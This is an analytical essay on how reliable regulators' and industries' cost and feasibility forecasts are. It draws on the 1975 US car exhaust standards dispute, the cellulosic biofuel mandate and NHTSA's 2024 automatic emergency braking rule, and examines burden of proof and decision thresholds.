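Sometimes the industry's cost forecast is more accurate than the regulator's. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Regulations*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that carmakers' cost estimates were usually higher than the agencies'. One example was the brake light mounted high in the middle of a car's rear. According to Harrington and colleagues, that light cost about twice what the agency had forecast, so the carmakers were right to expect a higher cost.

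NADA, the US car and truck dealers' association, announced a study which found that EPA's cost forecasts for the 2004 to 2010 exhaust limits had been too low by a factor of two to five. Truckinginfo's *ATD Study* reports that truck prices rose by more than $21,000, when EPA had forecast $5,000. The dealers were campaigning against new fuel economy rules at the time, and a price increase is not the same as a cost. Still, the manufacturer Peterbilt announced a surcharge of more than $9,200 a truck for the 2010 equipment alone, which is hard to reconcile with EPA's figure unless Peterbilt charged far more than the equipment cost.

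### Why a count of misses does not prove bias

Simpson, an economist at EPA, accepts that regulators' cost forecasts are too high more often than too low, but denies that this proves bias. Forecasts are biased if their errors don't average out to zero. Researchers usually average the ratio of forecast to outcome instead, or count how many forecasts were too high, and an unbiased forecaster can score badly on both measures.

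Start with the ratio. Suppose that a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150. The expected cost is 100, and a regulator who forecasts 100 is unbiased. But the average ratio of forecast to outcome is

½ × (100 / 50) + ½ × (100 / 150) = 1 + 0.33 = 1.33.

This average makes the regulator appear to overestimate costs by a third because it comes from dividing each forecast by its outcome. A small outcome makes that ratio very large, and a high outcome can't offset it because the ratio never falls below zero. Dividing the outcome by the forecast instead gives 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1.

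Counting how many forecasts were too high and how many were too low has a different flaw. It is a reliable test for bias only if costs are as likely to fall below their average as above it, and they may not be. Suppose a rule has an 80 percent chance of costing $60 million and a 20 percent chance of costing $260 million. The expected cost is again $100 million, but an unbiased forecast of $100 million will be too high four times out of five. Across 17 such rules, unbiased forecasts would typically be too high for about 14 and too low for about 3, the same totals as in the journal version of Harrington and colleagues' study.

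One reason Simpson gives to expect this kind of skew is that total cost is the product of two uncertain numbers, the unit cost and the number of units. Occasionally both are large, which makes the total very large. If each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, about 60 percent of totals will be below the average.

If this argument is right, the record doesn't prove that the forecasts were biased, but it doesn't show that they were unbiased either. For skew to explain the record, a few rules must have cost far more than expected. None of the 25 rules in Harrington and colleagues' sample is an obvious example. The two whose total costs were underestimated were both fairly small, and overestimates were more common among the larger rules. But a sample of 25 could easily miss a rare, very large overrun.

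Simpson also tried a better test, fitting a straight line to the forecasts and outcomes of 18 rules. If forecasts are unbiased, the line should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The result was

outcome = −0.092 + 0.948 × forecast,

with standard errors of 0.132 for the intercept and 0.084 for the slope. Neither number is reliably different from its target. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.77 to 1.13, so the data could hide a real tendency to forecast too high. Eight of the 18 rules were Dutch, and only one came from EPA. In the published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), Simpson warns against treating the result as strong evidence that forecasts are unbiased.

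The individual errors are more worrying than the average. The forecasts Simpson examined ranged from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times that cost. Even if a regulator's forecasts are right on average, that is little help in deciding about one rule.

### How researchers choose their cases

Researchers can study only rules that left usable data, and they prefer the interesting ones. Harrington and colleagues studied 25 rules, eight of which used economic incentives, such as tradable permits or tolls, although such rules are a tiny fraction of all regulation. They suggest that economists are proud of these schemes because they see them as their own ideas. Forecasts of unit cost were too high for seven of the eight.

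Without those eight rules, the unit cost forecasts no longer tend to be too high. Of the other 17, five were too high, six were too low and six were accurate. Incentive schemes may cost less than forecasters expect because they let firms choose where and how to cut pollution. But most safety requirements do not work that way, and for ordinary rules this record gives no reason to think that agencies overestimate the cost of compliance.

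The sulfur dioxide program is probably the most famous overestimate. Some early industry forecasts were as high as $1,500 a ton, but by 1999 companies could buy a permit to emit a ton for about $150. This tenfold gap doesn't show how far the forecasts overstated the average or total cost, because a permit price reflects the cost of removing one more ton. Forecasters also did not foresee that railroad deregulation and other changes unrelated to the program would cut emissions by about two million tons.

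EPA's forecast of the program's total cost was much more accurate. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) cites studies that put the actual cost at $700 million to $900 million a year in 1995 and 1996. EPA had forecast $700 million to $1.5 billion.

Another kind of selection matters more for infeasibility claims. If a regulator believes a firm and drops the rule, the claim is never tested, so nobody learns whether it was false. The claims that do get tested are mostly those that regulators rejected, presumably because they looked weak. If so, the famous cases make firms seem less truthful than they are. They also don't show how many achievable rules regulators dropped because they believed false claims.

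### What 13 later rules add

Fraas and colleagues used only peer-reviewed studies. They found 28, covering 13 EPA rules issued between 1979 and 2010. Half of the studies were about power plants, which publish unusually detailed data. A journal version, *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2023), covers the same number of studies and rules.

They reached no general verdict on whether EPA's cost forecasts are too high. They could judge the total cost forecasts for only three rules. EPA had probably overestimated the cost of two and was about right on the third, the sulfur dioxide program. EPA probably overestimated unit costs for four rules and underestimated them for at least two. EPA was just as cautious about generalizing in 2014, after four case studies of its own.

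The findings were more definite about how firms complied. For 10 of the 13 rules, firms did not comply in the way EPA had expected. EPA thought most car plants would meet a limit on toxic paint fumes by adding equipment to clean the exhaust air, but carmakers mostly had their suppliers change the paint, which was much cheaper. When EPA tightened the limit on arsenic in drinking water, it left an iron-based treatment out of its forecast because the method was still in pilot research, but many water systems later used it.

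If EPA usually fails to predict how firms will comply with a rule, even after hearing from the whole industry, then a firm's estimate based on one method is not a reliable estimate of what the rule will cost. Under a performance standard, the firm may never use that method.

However, the new method may not be cheaper. EPA expected railroads to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives to meet its 1998 limits. They rebuilt only 6 percent of the engines, possibly because they preferred to delay the expense and accept higher running costs. For some types of locomotive, the unit cost was probably higher than EPA had forecast.

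### The fuel that did not arrive

Forecasters can also expect too much innovation. In the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, the US Congress required fuel companies to use rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel, made from grasses, wood and farm waste instead of corn. The law called for 100 million gallons in 2010, 250 million in 2011 and 500 million in 2012, reaching 16 billion in 2022. Producers supplied no qualifying fuel in 2010 or 2011, and only about 20,000 gallons in 2012.

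Congress had foreseen some risk of a shortfall, so it required EPA to lower a year's requirement to the volume it expected producers to deliver if that was below the target. For 2012, EPA set the requirement at 8.65 million gallons, which was less than 2 percent of the original target but still more than 400 times what producers delivered.

The oil industry sued, and in *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013) the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the 2012 figure. EPA had leaned toward a high number partly to encourage the new industry, and the court held that the agency should have made a neutral prediction. The judges also distinguished the fuel mandate from other technology-forcing rules. Carmakers under pressure from the Clean Air Act could develop cleaner cars themselves, but the refiners who had to buy the fuel were not the companies trying to make it.

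So the refiners were right that the 2012 requirement was infeasible, and enforcing it against them was a wrong denial. An existence proof would not have exposed the problem, because people already knew how to make cellulosic ethanol in small amounts. Fraas and colleagues note that producers failed to make it on a commercial scale. Companies met the wider renewable fuel mandate with more biodiesel and imported sugarcane ethanol.

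EPA also misjudged fuel prices. It assumed that by 2022 a gallon of gasoline would cost almost twice as much as a gallon of ethanol, so the mandate would save money overall. Instead, the two prices stayed close together. Fraas and colleagues conclude that EPA probably underestimated the mandate's cost.

### How much to discount a forecast

The record doesn't justify automatically lowering a regulator's own forecast of unit cost, unless the rule gives firms unusual freedom in how they comply. Forecasts of total cost do tend to be too high, though not always by much. Simpson cites eight Dutch environmental rules whose combined forecast was only 13 percent above the later cost. If the total looks too high because fewer firms will comply, or because they have less pollution to remove, the regulator should lower its estimate of the benefits too.

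A firm's forecast deserves a larger discount, but no single percentage works for every forecast. If a regulator had halved every carmaker's forecast in the EPA study, the worst overestimate would have fallen from 2.4 to 1.2 times the actual cost, but the worst underestimate would have fallen from half the actual cost to a quarter.

How much to discount a firm's cost forecast should depend on how the firm made it. A large discount is reasonable if the firm priced only equipment already on sale, assumed that every product would need it, or allowed no time for costs to fall. The discount should be smaller if the firm has signed contracts with suppliers or has already fitted the safeguard to some of its products. The type of work also matters. According to The American Prospect, forecasts have tended to be too high for cutting emissions but too low for cleaning up existing pollution.

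If a firm has not shown how it calculated its cost forecast, a regulator can start from its own forecast and treat the firm's as one point in a wide range. But the regulator should not discount a claim that nobody can supply the safeguard. That claim is about quantity and timing, so the regulator has to check who will make the safeguard, how much they can deliver and when.

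## Who must prove what: the 1975 car exhaust standards

Regulators often have to rule on an infeasibility claim before the evidence is complete, so the result can depend on who has to prove what. American officials and judges faced this problem in 1972 and 1973, when carmakers asked for a one-year delay of the 1975 exhaust standards. EPA refused, a court found the refusal badly supported, and EPA then granted the delay on conditions. Their arguments, including the mistakes, are a useful model of procedure.

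### The 90 percent cut

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in new cars' exhaust by at least 90 percent from 1970 levels, starting with 1975 models. EPA turned this into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. A car had to stay within them for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first. The Act also required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides, starting with 1976 models.

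Congress based the 1975 standards on estimates of what public health required. The government had previously treated similar levels as a goal for 1980. Earlier laws had tied the limits to what was technically feasible, but progress under them was slow, and in 1969 the Justice Department accused the carmakers of conspiring to delay it.

Congress knew that the industry might fail, so it added what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". A carmaker could ask EPA's Administrator to suspend the limits for one year. Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the appeals court's opinion in the dispute, sets out the four conditions. The Administrator had to find that:

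1. the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
2. the applicant had made all good faith efforts to comply;
3. the applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
4. a study by the National Academy of Sciences, and any other information, had not indicated that the technology was available.

The good faith condition guards against a firm that makes its claim of infeasibility true by not trying to meet the standard. The applicant must prove that the technology is not available, and the Academy's study adds evidence from a body that sells neither cars nor pollution controls. But the Academy was less independent than it looked. At a March 1972 hearing, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Implementation of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970* (1972), Senator Thomas Eagleton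 complained that the carmakers were relying mainly on an Academy report that was itself based mainly on their data.

### One car out of 500

Volvo applied for a suspension on March 13, 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. William Ruckelshaus, EPA's Administrator, had 60 days to decide. He held public hearings and subpoenaed eight other vehicle manufacturers, as well as suppliers of pollution controls. This gave him results from 500 test vehicles, 384 run by the vehicle manufacturers and 116 by the suppliers.

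The most promising device was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe. A metal inside it, such as platinum, helps turn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. Lead from gasoline can coat the metal and stop it working, so a converter that works well at first may not last.

Only one of the 500 vehicles, a Chrysler (car 333), met the limits. It had not run 50,000 miles, and it passed only if EPA ignored some high readings that the agency blamed on engine faults. No car with all the equipment that an applicant planned for 1975 had run 50,000 miles. General Motors told Eagleton's hearing that a few of its experimental systems had done so, but that none had stayed within the limits throughout.

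General Motors' best evidence that it could not meet the standards was about durability. According to the Senate Committee on Public Works, the company had run 380 experimental cars for a total of 2.4 million miles and tested more than 600 catalysts from 42 suppliers. Some of its one-off cars met the limits when they had run less than 500 miles. But some of the promising catalysts lasted less than 5,000 miles, and in some tests emissions more than tripled by 50,000 miles.

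The suppliers were more hopeful. According to *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history written for the US transport department, the catalyst maker Engelhard announced that a converter had met the limits for 25,000 miles, and later in 1972 for the full 50,000. Ford, which was developing the device with Engelhard, replied that the tests had used lead-free gasoline and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975. It also objected that Engelhard had not followed the official driving cycle. Because these objections concerned the test conditions, the two companies could accept the same readings and still disagree about whether the car had passed.

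Ruckelshaus had little usable data because the companies had used different test procedures, rarely repeated a test and seldom explained the adjustments they made. He forecast what the cars would emit at 50,000 miles and, based on that forecast, refused all five applications on May 12, 1972.

### How EPA made its forecast

EPA's basic formula was

50,000-mile emissions = 4,000-mile emissions × deterioration factor.

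An engine's emissions are fairly stable at 4,000 miles. The deterioration factor is the ratio of later emissions to emissions at that point, so a factor of 2 means they double. EPA adjusted the figures for the lead it expected in 1975 gasoline and for differences between prototypes and production cars. It also assumed that owners would maintain their cars and replace the catalyst once.

For car 333, EPA multiplied a starting figure of 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile by a factor of 0.67 and forecast 0.18 grams, less than half the limit of 0.41. The National Academy of Sciences had used a factor of 2.5 in its own work, which would have given 0.68 grams, well over the limit. The comparison is rough, because EPA's factor allowed for a new catalyst partway through. But the car would pass with any factor below about 1.5 and fail with any higher one, so the forecast depended almost entirely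 on the factor, which nobody had measured over the full distance.

A deterioration factor below 1 means a car's emissions fall as it ages. EPA's average factors for Ford were 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, and EPA never explained why there should be no deterioration. Other data suggested that Ford's catalysts did deteriorate, since they removed only 21 to 53 percent of the hydrocarbons at 50,000 miles. For Chrysler, EPA got a factor below 1 by dropping the readings it blamed on engine faults, although cars in ordinary use have engine faults too. It also added 10 percent for the effect of lead without saying where the figure came from.

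The forecast for General Motors was weaker still. The company had concentrated on a different kind of catalyst and had no suitable car on which EPA could base its forecast. EPA instead took the emissions of a General Motors engine with no catalyst and calculated what they would be with the Engelhard catalyst, which Engelhard and others had tested mainly on Fords.

EPA's forecast that the three largest carmakers could comply rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car. EPA gave no margin of error, although the Academy had put the error in the manufacturers' data alone at 20 to 30 percent either way. Leventhal imagined EPA replying that a single working light bulb is enough to prove the principle, and he answered that no bulb had worked yet.

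### How the court divided the burden

The court ruled on February 10, 1973. It first rejected the carmakers' broadest argument, that "available" technology meant technology that existed when they applied. Production was still about two years away, and the companies' own engineers had admitted that they could keep improving the design during that time, so EPA was entitled to predict progress.

The carmakers also could not demand a suspension just because some models would fail. The court was inclined to agree with EPA that the law allowed a smaller choice of cars and engines, as long as the industry could meet basic demand for new cars. But EPA had not checked whether the factories could switch to the compliant models fast enough, and the court told it to check. The judges took light trucks out of the standard, since Congress had meant it for passenger cars. International Harvester had shown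 that it could not meet the limits with vehicles powerful enough to haul heavy loads.

On the main question, the court divided the burden of proof between the carmakers and EPA. The carmakers had to produce test data because they had it. Once those data showed that no car had met the limits for 50,000 miles, EPA could still respond with a prediction, but it had to show that its method was reliable. This burden fell on EPA because it had designed the method, and the companies could hardly be expected to disprove an assumption EPA had not explained. EPA had not justified its prediction, so the carmakers' tests were the only solid evidence left.

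EPA also argued that, even if its forecast was unsound, the companies had not submitted enough evidence to prove their case. Leventhal thought this came close to demanding proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The companies had submitted all the available data, and EPA had not specifically asked for more. The companies only had to show that the technology was more likely than not unavailable.

This division of the burden can reward a firm for hardly trying. The firm decides which tests to run, so if it makes little effort it will have only failures to report, and those failures will count as evidence for it. The good faith condition is supposed to prevent this, but Ruckelshaus had not ruled on it in 1972. Partly for that reason, the court refused to order a suspension and sent the case back to him.

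Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought judges should not evaluate deterioration factors. He would have required EPA to open its method to challenge and cross-examination before it decided. EPA published its technical analysis in July 1972, more than two months after refusing the applications, so the companies could not criticize it at the hearings. If they had, EPA would have had to explain the factors below 1 while there was still time to correct them.

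### When to refuse a delay

The court also said that the standard of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A simple calculation shows why. Let *p* now be the probability that the industry can meet the standard on time. Let *D* be the loss from a wrong denial (enforcing a standard the industry cannot meet) and *G* the loss from a wrong grant (delaying a standard it could have met).

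If the regulator denies the suspension, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*D*. If it grants the suspension, the expected loss is *pG*. It should deny the suspension when

(1 − *p*)*D* < *pG*,

which is the same as

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *G*).

Suppose a wrong denial is nine times as harmful as a wrong grant, so that *D* = 9 and *G* = 1. The regulator should then refuse a delay only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the industry can comply. If *D* = 1 and *G* = 9, it should refuse whenever that probability is above 10 percent. Two regulators can therefore both read the engineering correctly, agree that the probability is 60 percent, and still reach opposite decisions.

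Each standard of proof implies a view of how these two losses compare. If the firms must show that infeasibility is more likely than not, the threshold is 50 percent, which is right if the losses are equal. If they must prove it with 95 percent certainty, the threshold falls to 5 percent, which makes sense only if a wrong grant is 19 times as harmful as a wrong denial.

The court believed that wrongly denying the delay would do more harm than wrongly granting it. About one American job in seven depended on the car, and a standard the big companies could not meet would in theory shut them down. The Academy expected a one-year delay to have little effect on total emissions. Cars from the 1974 model year would already emit 80 percent less hydrocarbon and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. Refusing the delay could make the air dirtier if the new cars were so expensive or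 drove so badly that people kept their old ones.

The judges never put numbers on *D*, *G* or *p*. If they had, they might have noticed that their view of the losses implied a threshold above 50 percent, and so a standard of proof even easier on the carmakers than the one they chose.

### Which mistake can be corrected

George Allen, an EPA official on the hearing panel, had argued that wrongly denying the car companies a delay was safer than wrongly granting one. If EPA refused the delay and nobody could meet the limits in 1975, the companies could apply again and EPA could relax the limits. If EPA granted a delay that turned out to be unnecessary, the companies would already have relied on it, and he thought EPA probably couldn't correct the mistake.

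In the formula, a chance to correct the mistake later makes *D* smaller. If relaxing the limits in 1974 would avoid eight-ninths of the harm, *D* falls from 9 to 1, and the threshold falls from 90 percent to 50 percent.

The court agreed that the government would never really shut down the car industry, but it objected that relaxing the limits late would hurt whichever company had prepared best. On the evidence from 1972, that was Ford, which had worked closely with Engelhard, while General Motors had backed a less effective catalyst. If General Motors could not comply in 1974, EPA would probably relax the limits to a level General Motors could meet, after Ford had already equipped its factories to meet the stricter ones.

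Buyers get little personal benefit from their own car's clean exhaust, so being ahead on emissions would not have brought Ford the usual advantage. People also expected the new controls to make cars slower, less fuel-efficient and harder to start in the cold. Ford might therefore have ended up selling worse cars at higher prices because it had obeyed the law, and Leventhal saw no remedy for this.

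The leader's loss must be added to *D*. If it is worth 2 on the same scale, *D* rises from 1 to 3 and the threshold rises from 50 to 75 percent. Companies that have watched a leader lose money will also be slower to prepare for the next rule. Relaxing a standard before the factories are ready does less of this damage than relaxing it afterwards, so a regulator that may have to relax a standard should try to find out early whether it must.

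### The April 1973 settlement

Ruckelshaus held more than two weeks of new hearings in March 1973. This time EPA sent the companies its proposed method first, discussed it with their engineers, and dropped or changed many of the assumptions they disputed. It analyzed each family of engines separately instead of picking the best car. It then simulated the official tests, using about 250,000 calculations, and counted only results in which it had 95 percent confidence.

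The Senate Committee on Public Works printed Ruckelshaus's April 11 decision in *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). EPA was now confident that General Motors could certify cars making up at least 93 percent of its sales. The figure was 55 percent for Ford, 26 percent each for American Motors and International Harvester, and zero for Chrysler. For the whole industry it was 66 percent, which Ruckelshaus thought too low to meet basic demand.

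General Motors, which the court had treated as the laggard, was now ahead of Ford. Six cars from its latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles, and three of them met the limits at the end. The court's worry about penalizing the leader still made sense, but it now applied to General Motors instead of Ford.

Honda had designed a new engine that met the limits without a catalyst, and Ruckelshaus accepted it as proof that this was possible. But he also found that the other manufacturers would need considerably more than five years to convert their factories to build it, so they would have to rely on catalysts for 1975.

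Ruckelshaus thought enough models could probably pass the official tests, but he based his decision on the risk of trying to put a new device on about ten million cars in its first year. General Motors had shortened its usual testing of machinery and was planning its production lines while engineers were still designing the converter. The Cry Wolf Project quotes a March 1973 warning from the company's vice president Ernest Starkman that "complete stoppage of the entire production" was conceivable if the government forced it to fit converters to all its 1975 models.

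This claim was much narrower than saying that converters did not work. It was also hard to test because, as General Motors' witnesses admitted, they mainly feared problems they could not yet identify. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might well have discounted the warning if only carmakers had given it. But Walker Manufacturing, which made the converters' containers, was just as worried, and the catalyst maker W. R. Grace had milder concerns. Four other suppliers were more optimistic about their own output, but none disputed that the process as a whole might run into trouble. These companies stood to gain from an immediate national requirement, so he gave weight to their evidence when it supported delay.

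He granted the suspension, but replaced the original limits with two sets of interim standards. All figures are in grams per mile.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limits, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim national limits, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim California limits, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

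Ruckelshaus expected manufacturers to need catalysts on every conventional car they sold in California, but on few sold elsewhere. California had the worst smog, about a tenth of national car sales, and officials experienced in enforcing the state's own standards. General Motors and Ford had proposed introducing catalysts there first.

The EPA administrator could have set one national limit strict enough to force some cars to use catalysts. But the companies with the dirtiest engines would have had to fit most of the catalysts, while those with cleaner engines would have learned nothing about making them. Under the California plan, every company had to fit catalysts to part of each model line, and none had to risk its whole output. A regulator could offer AI developers a similar conditional extension.

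Ruckelshaus described the settlement's harm to air quality as modest, but his staff had looked at 25 regions that needed extra traffic controls because of carbon monoxide, and they expected no measurable difference in only seven. For smog formed from hydrocarbons, they expected no measurable difference in 21 of 26 regions.

### Chrysler's good faith

Ruckelshaus also had to decide whether the companies had really tried. Chrysler had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. In September 1972 it chose Universal Oil Products to supply its catalysts, although it had never tested that company's version of the chosen design in a vehicle. All nine cars in its own durability tests of the design had used Engelhard's catalysts.

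Engelhard said that Chrysler was punishing it for telling EPA that the limits were achievable. Chrysler denied this, and Ruckelshaus could not determine who was right. He did conclude that price had been a dominant influence and that Chrysler had sacrificed some technical progress to save about $5 a car.

He nevertheless found, "with serious reservations", that Chrysler had acted in good faith. Without that finding, Chrysler could not have received the suspension and might have had to close in 1975, harming workers and suppliers who had done nothing wrong. He would not impose so severe a penalty unless he was nearly certain that Chrysler had acted in bad faith. So Chrysler got the same extra year as Ford and General Motors, which had spent far more.

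A smaller penalty might have been a better deterrent. According to the magazine Resources, the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 introduced penalties based on the cost of compliance, so that firms would not profit from delaying the purchase of pollution controls. With such penalties, Ruckelshaus could have charged Chrysler for its delay without shutting the company down.

### What the carmakers did next

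Both sides attacked the settlement. Time reported that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called it "capitulation", while Henry Ford II doubted that his company could meet even the interim limits without catalysts on most of its cars. Ruckelshaus expected that only about 10 percent of 1975 cars sold outside California would need catalysts.

Ford's prediction was closer. Dexter reports that Ford fitted catalysts to 70 percent of its 1975 cars, Chrysler to 75 percent, American Motors to a third and General Motors to all of them. *Clean Air Act* (Muskie, 1975) reprints a Science magazine article that gives 85 percent for General Motors. Either way, General Motors had warned that fitting catalysts this widely might stop production, and then did it more or less by choice. According to Dexter, it fitted them even to small cars that could have met the interim limits without them.

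General Motors favored the catalyst because it saved fuel. Engineers had been adjusting engines to run cleanly in ways that made them less efficient, and with a catalyst in the exhaust pipe they no longer had to. *Auto Emissions Fact Sheet* (Muskie, 1977) gives a rise of 13.5 percent in average fuel economy between 1974 and 1975 models. Chrysler had forecast that the 1975 standards would increase fuel use, but its cars' fuel economy improved by 12 percent. Senator Edmund Muskie was campaigning for stricter limits at the time, though the improvement is consistent with General Motors' enthusiasm for the catalyst.

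The Henry Ford museum's catalog entry *10 Millionth Catalytic Converter Built by AC Spark Plug Division* records that one division of General Motors had built ten million converters by July 14, 1976. This suggests that the company had exaggerated the danger to production, but doesn't prove it. If supplies had failed, General Motors might have been able to sell some models without converters under the interim limits, a fallback it would not have had under the original limits.

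The industry had better grounds for worrying about how the controls would perform in ordinary use. Muskie reported in 1977 that cars on the road emitted on average twice the carbon monoxide the standards allowed. In 1973, Ruckelshaus had said that a failed catalyst would sit harmlessly in the exhaust pipe while the car ran as before. But the Los Angeles Times' *Bad Converters Lead to New Recall by GM* describes recalls of 2.3 million General Motors cars from the 1981 to 1983 model years for essentially the same fault, converters that could become plugged and reduce engine power.

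### When cars met the original limits

In June 1976, California's air regulator announced that a Volvo with a newer type of converter had met the original limits for all three pollutants. The converter also removes nitrogen oxides, but needs a sensor to keep the mixture of air and fuel almost exactly right. Four test cars averaged 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides, after an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear. Critics pointed out that the engine had only four cylinders, that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, and that California's test was easier than EPA's. Still, Volvo was soon selling the car in California.

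Congress postponed the limits in 1974, and EPA postponed them again in 1975 because it feared that catalysts would emit dangerous amounts of sulfates, which they did not. Under the 1977 amendments, the original hydrocarbon limit took effect with 1980 models. Accounts differ on the timing for carbon monoxide. Resources describes a final tightening in 1981, which EPA could waive, while Dexter lists the original limit of 3.4 grams only from 1982. Congress kept the original nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams only as a research objective.

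The carmakers were probably right that they could not have supplied the whole market with compliant cars by 1975, although Chrysler was partly responsible for its own position. EPA was right that catalysts would work and that carmakers could develop them quickly once they had to. The court was right to distrust EPA's 1972 forecast that all three of the largest carmakers could comply. When EPA repeated the analysis with better methods, it could not be confident that any of Chrysler's cars would comply.

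But Allen had a point about which mistake was harder to correct. The court weighed the harm of a single year's delay and regarded the 1976 deadline as absolute. The hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late. If each year of delay does the same harm, *G* should have been 5 instead of 1, and with *D* at 9 the threshold for refusing the suspension falls from 90 percent to 64 percent. The 1973 decision can't fairly be blamed for all five years, since an oil embargo, a recession and the sulfate scare came in between. Still, a regulator estimating the harm of a one-year extension should include the chance of further extensions.

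## From one working car to every car: demonstrations in automotive safety

In the 1972 exhaust dispute, EPA had one car out of 500 that met the limits, and the court would not accept a forecast that relied so heavily on that car. In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also relied on very few successful cars when it issued a rule requiring cars to brake by themselves in time to avoid a crash. Carmakers called the rule practically impossible, and two and a half years later NHTSA proposed giving them more time.

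A rule covers every car a company sells, so a regulator needs more than an existence proof.

| Step | What the evidence must show | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One success | A car passes the test once | The car was lucky |
| Repeatability | The same car passes every time, in any laboratory | There were too few runs |
| Product range | Heavy, cheap and unusual models pass too | The testers chose the best models |
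| Mass production | Factories can build it by the deadline, and each copy passes | Engineers tuned the prototype by hand |
| Performance in use | It protects people on real roads without creating new dangers | The test leaves out conditions that drivers meet |

A regulator can issue a rule before firms have completed every step, as any technology-forcing rule requires, but it needs good reason to expect that they can complete the rest by the deadline.

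### The no-contact rule

Automatic emergency braking detects an obstacle with cameras, radar or both, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit it to at least 95 percent of their cars, vans and pickups. All 20 have done so, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. The standard was low, because a system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in a single test at 25 mph. A qualifying car could still hit the obstacle at 15 mph.

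Congress made automatic emergency braking compulsory in 2021 and left NHTSA to set the performance standard. The 2024 rule is much stricter than the carmakers' promise. On a test track, a car must avoid touching the vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and must also avoid pedestrian dummies. Most manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply. The rule doesn't specify which sensors to use, or when and how hard the car should brake.

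The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking standard. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, told Congress that the standard was "practically impossible with available technology" and that only one vehicle in NHTSA's tests had met the stopping requirements. Both statements appear in the Alliance's *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), which announced a lawsuit against the rule. They are hard to reconcile, because the one vehicle used available technology. The claim of impossibility makes more sense if Bozzella meant that carmakers could not meet the standard across their whole range by 2029. He preferred the European standard, which allows a system to soften a crash instead of preventing it.

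### What the best cars did

In November 2024, NHTSA (2024) rejected the industry's main requests, replying that one car had met the requirements without being designed to and sold for less than the market average. The Alliance objected that even this car had made contact in at least one run of the hardest test. In that test, two cars travel at 50 mph, 12 meters (about half a second) apart, and the one in front brakes.

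The Alliance described the runs correctly. By NHTSA's own account, one car passed every other test but in this one touched the car in front on three of the five runs, at about 3 mph or less. Another car passed this test every time. So at least one car had met each requirement, but no car had met all of them on every run. NHTSA argued that the law doesn't require a single car to have met them all. That is a fair reading of a law meant to force manufacturers to develop technology, but it leaves open whether one car can meet every requirement, because the settings that help it in the hardest test might make it worse in another.

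Five runs is also a very small sample. A car that passes all five could still have a failure rate as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. NHTSA had better evidence that a car could pass the test than that any car could pass it reliably.

The carmakers asked for a more forgiving pass mark, such as avoiding contact on five runs out of seven, but NHTSA refused. Suppose a car avoids contact on each run with probability *q*, independently of the other runs. Its chance of passing *n* runs in a row is *q*ⁿ, so a car that succeeds 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 runs. A manufacturer facing a rule with no allowance for failure therefore has to build a car considerably better than 99 percent reliable. But the five-out-of-seven mark is very lenient, since a car that hits the target on three runs in ten would pass about 65 percent of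 the time.

Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, or 6 mph. With that allowance, the car that failed three runs would have passed them all. NHTSA calculated that the allowance would lead to an additional 2,192 minor, 31 moderate and 3 serious pedestrian injuries and 1 pedestrian death each year. It valued these at $179.1 million, or 4.9 percent of the benefits of the rule's pedestrian requirements. NHTSA considered that loss too large and wrote that hitting a person was unacceptable at any speed. Still, the carmakers could have delivered about 95 percent of the pedestrian benefits under the weaker rule, so the two sides were much closer on this point than "practically impossible" suggests.

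### From one model to the fleet

For evidence about the wider range of cars, NHTSA cited IIHS tests in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 43.5 mph. Ten percent of 2023 models avoided a collision on every run, compared with 56 percent of 2024 models.

That is a large improvement for one model year, and it supports the view that carmakers had been doing much less than they could. They had an incentive because IIHS was introducing a harder test for its published ratings. But the figure covers only one scenario, at a speed well below the rule's maximum. Stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so a car needs about twice as much road to stop from 62 mph as from 43.5 mph, and its sensors have to recognize the obstacle from correspondingly farther away. The first gains may also have been the easiest. If carmakers achieved them with better software, the remaining models might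 need new sensors.

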